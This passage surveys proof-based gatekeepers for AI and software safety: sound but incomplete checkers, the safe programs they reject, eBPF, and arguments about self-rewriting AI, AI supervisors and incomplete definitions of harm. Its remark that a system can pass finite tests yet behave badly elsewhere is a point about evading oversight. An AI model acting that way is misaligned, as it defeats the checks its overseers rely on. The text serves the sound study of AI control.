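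Supporters drop the requirement to answer correctly about every program. Their gatekeeper rejects any program that lacks a valid proof, so it never has to decide whether an unproved program is safe. Pérez-Acle states what such a gatekeeper needs. Let O be the programs it must admit, P all the safe programs and A the programs it does admit. It succeeds if O ⊆ A ⊆ P, meaning it admits everything it must and nothing unsafe. Turing's result rules out a gatekeeper that admits exactly the safe programs, but does not rule out one that admits only some of them.

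Every such gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs one that searches for a proof of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If a proof existed, the program would be unsafe, so a sound gatekeeper can never have one. The search therefore never succeeds and the program never performs the forbidden action, but the gatekeeper still has to reject it. Rejecting this particular program is no practical loss, since it does nothing useful.

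A more practical loss is a program whose safety depends on a hard theorem. Pérez-Acle's example tests even numbers in turn and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A gatekeeper would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is such a sum, to admit the program. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a gatekeeper also blocks legitimate actions whose proofs are too complex for it. For example, a route planner might always finish quickly in practice although nobody can prove a time limit. Its developer could make the proof easy by adding a counter that stops the search after a million steps. The planner would then occasionally return no route.

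Programs that use machine learning would probably be the largest loss if proof were required. Nobody can state the full requirement for recognising pedestrians or tumours in scans, so a gatekeeper that demanded proof that a program meets it would reject even tumour-detection programs that outperform doctors.

Simulations suggest that the losses depend heavily on the property being checked. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them as never performing the forbidden action. The methods did worse on confidentiality, which requires that the published output not depend on a secret. They certified only 42.6% of the programs whose confidentiality status was known. These programs are tiny, so the percentages give little idea of the losses for real software. Linux already uses a gatekeeper of this kind, called eBPF,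 for small programs that extend its kernel, and it admits only those it can prove safe.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a safety certificate cannot stay valid for an AI system that rewrites itself, because no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether its next version will still be safe. Adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because a sufficiently capable supervisor has the same problem. But a theorem about every self-modifying system doesn't rule out a proof about one that engineers design to be provable. They could let an AI rewrite everything except a separate gatekeeper that checks all its outputs, and the guarantee about those outputs would still hold after each rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the allowed modifications can keep the theorem from applying, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement.

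Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. A system can behave correctly on those inputs and badly on all others, which is a sound argument against relying on tests but not against proofs about the program's code.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of harm must be incomplete. Young treats "harm" as an uncertain quantity, O, and H(O) measures the uncertainty about what counts as harm. If the concept is ambiguous, the information that a specification, I, provides about O is always less than H(O). This strict inequality depends on Young's premise that harm is external to the AI system, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already doubt that rules can capture such a concept.

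A gatekeeper can work without a complete definition of harm. Suppose an AI could take 100 actions, and people agree that 60 are harmless and 25 harmful but disagree about the other 15. A specification that permits only 50 of the harmless actions doesn't define where harm begins, but it blocks every harmful action. It also blocks ten actions that everyone would have accepted and all the disputed ones. Young's own remedy similarly uses hardware to limit a robot's speed, force and reach. A robot arm too weak to crush a patient cannot do so whatever its software does, but it may also be too weak to lift a patient.
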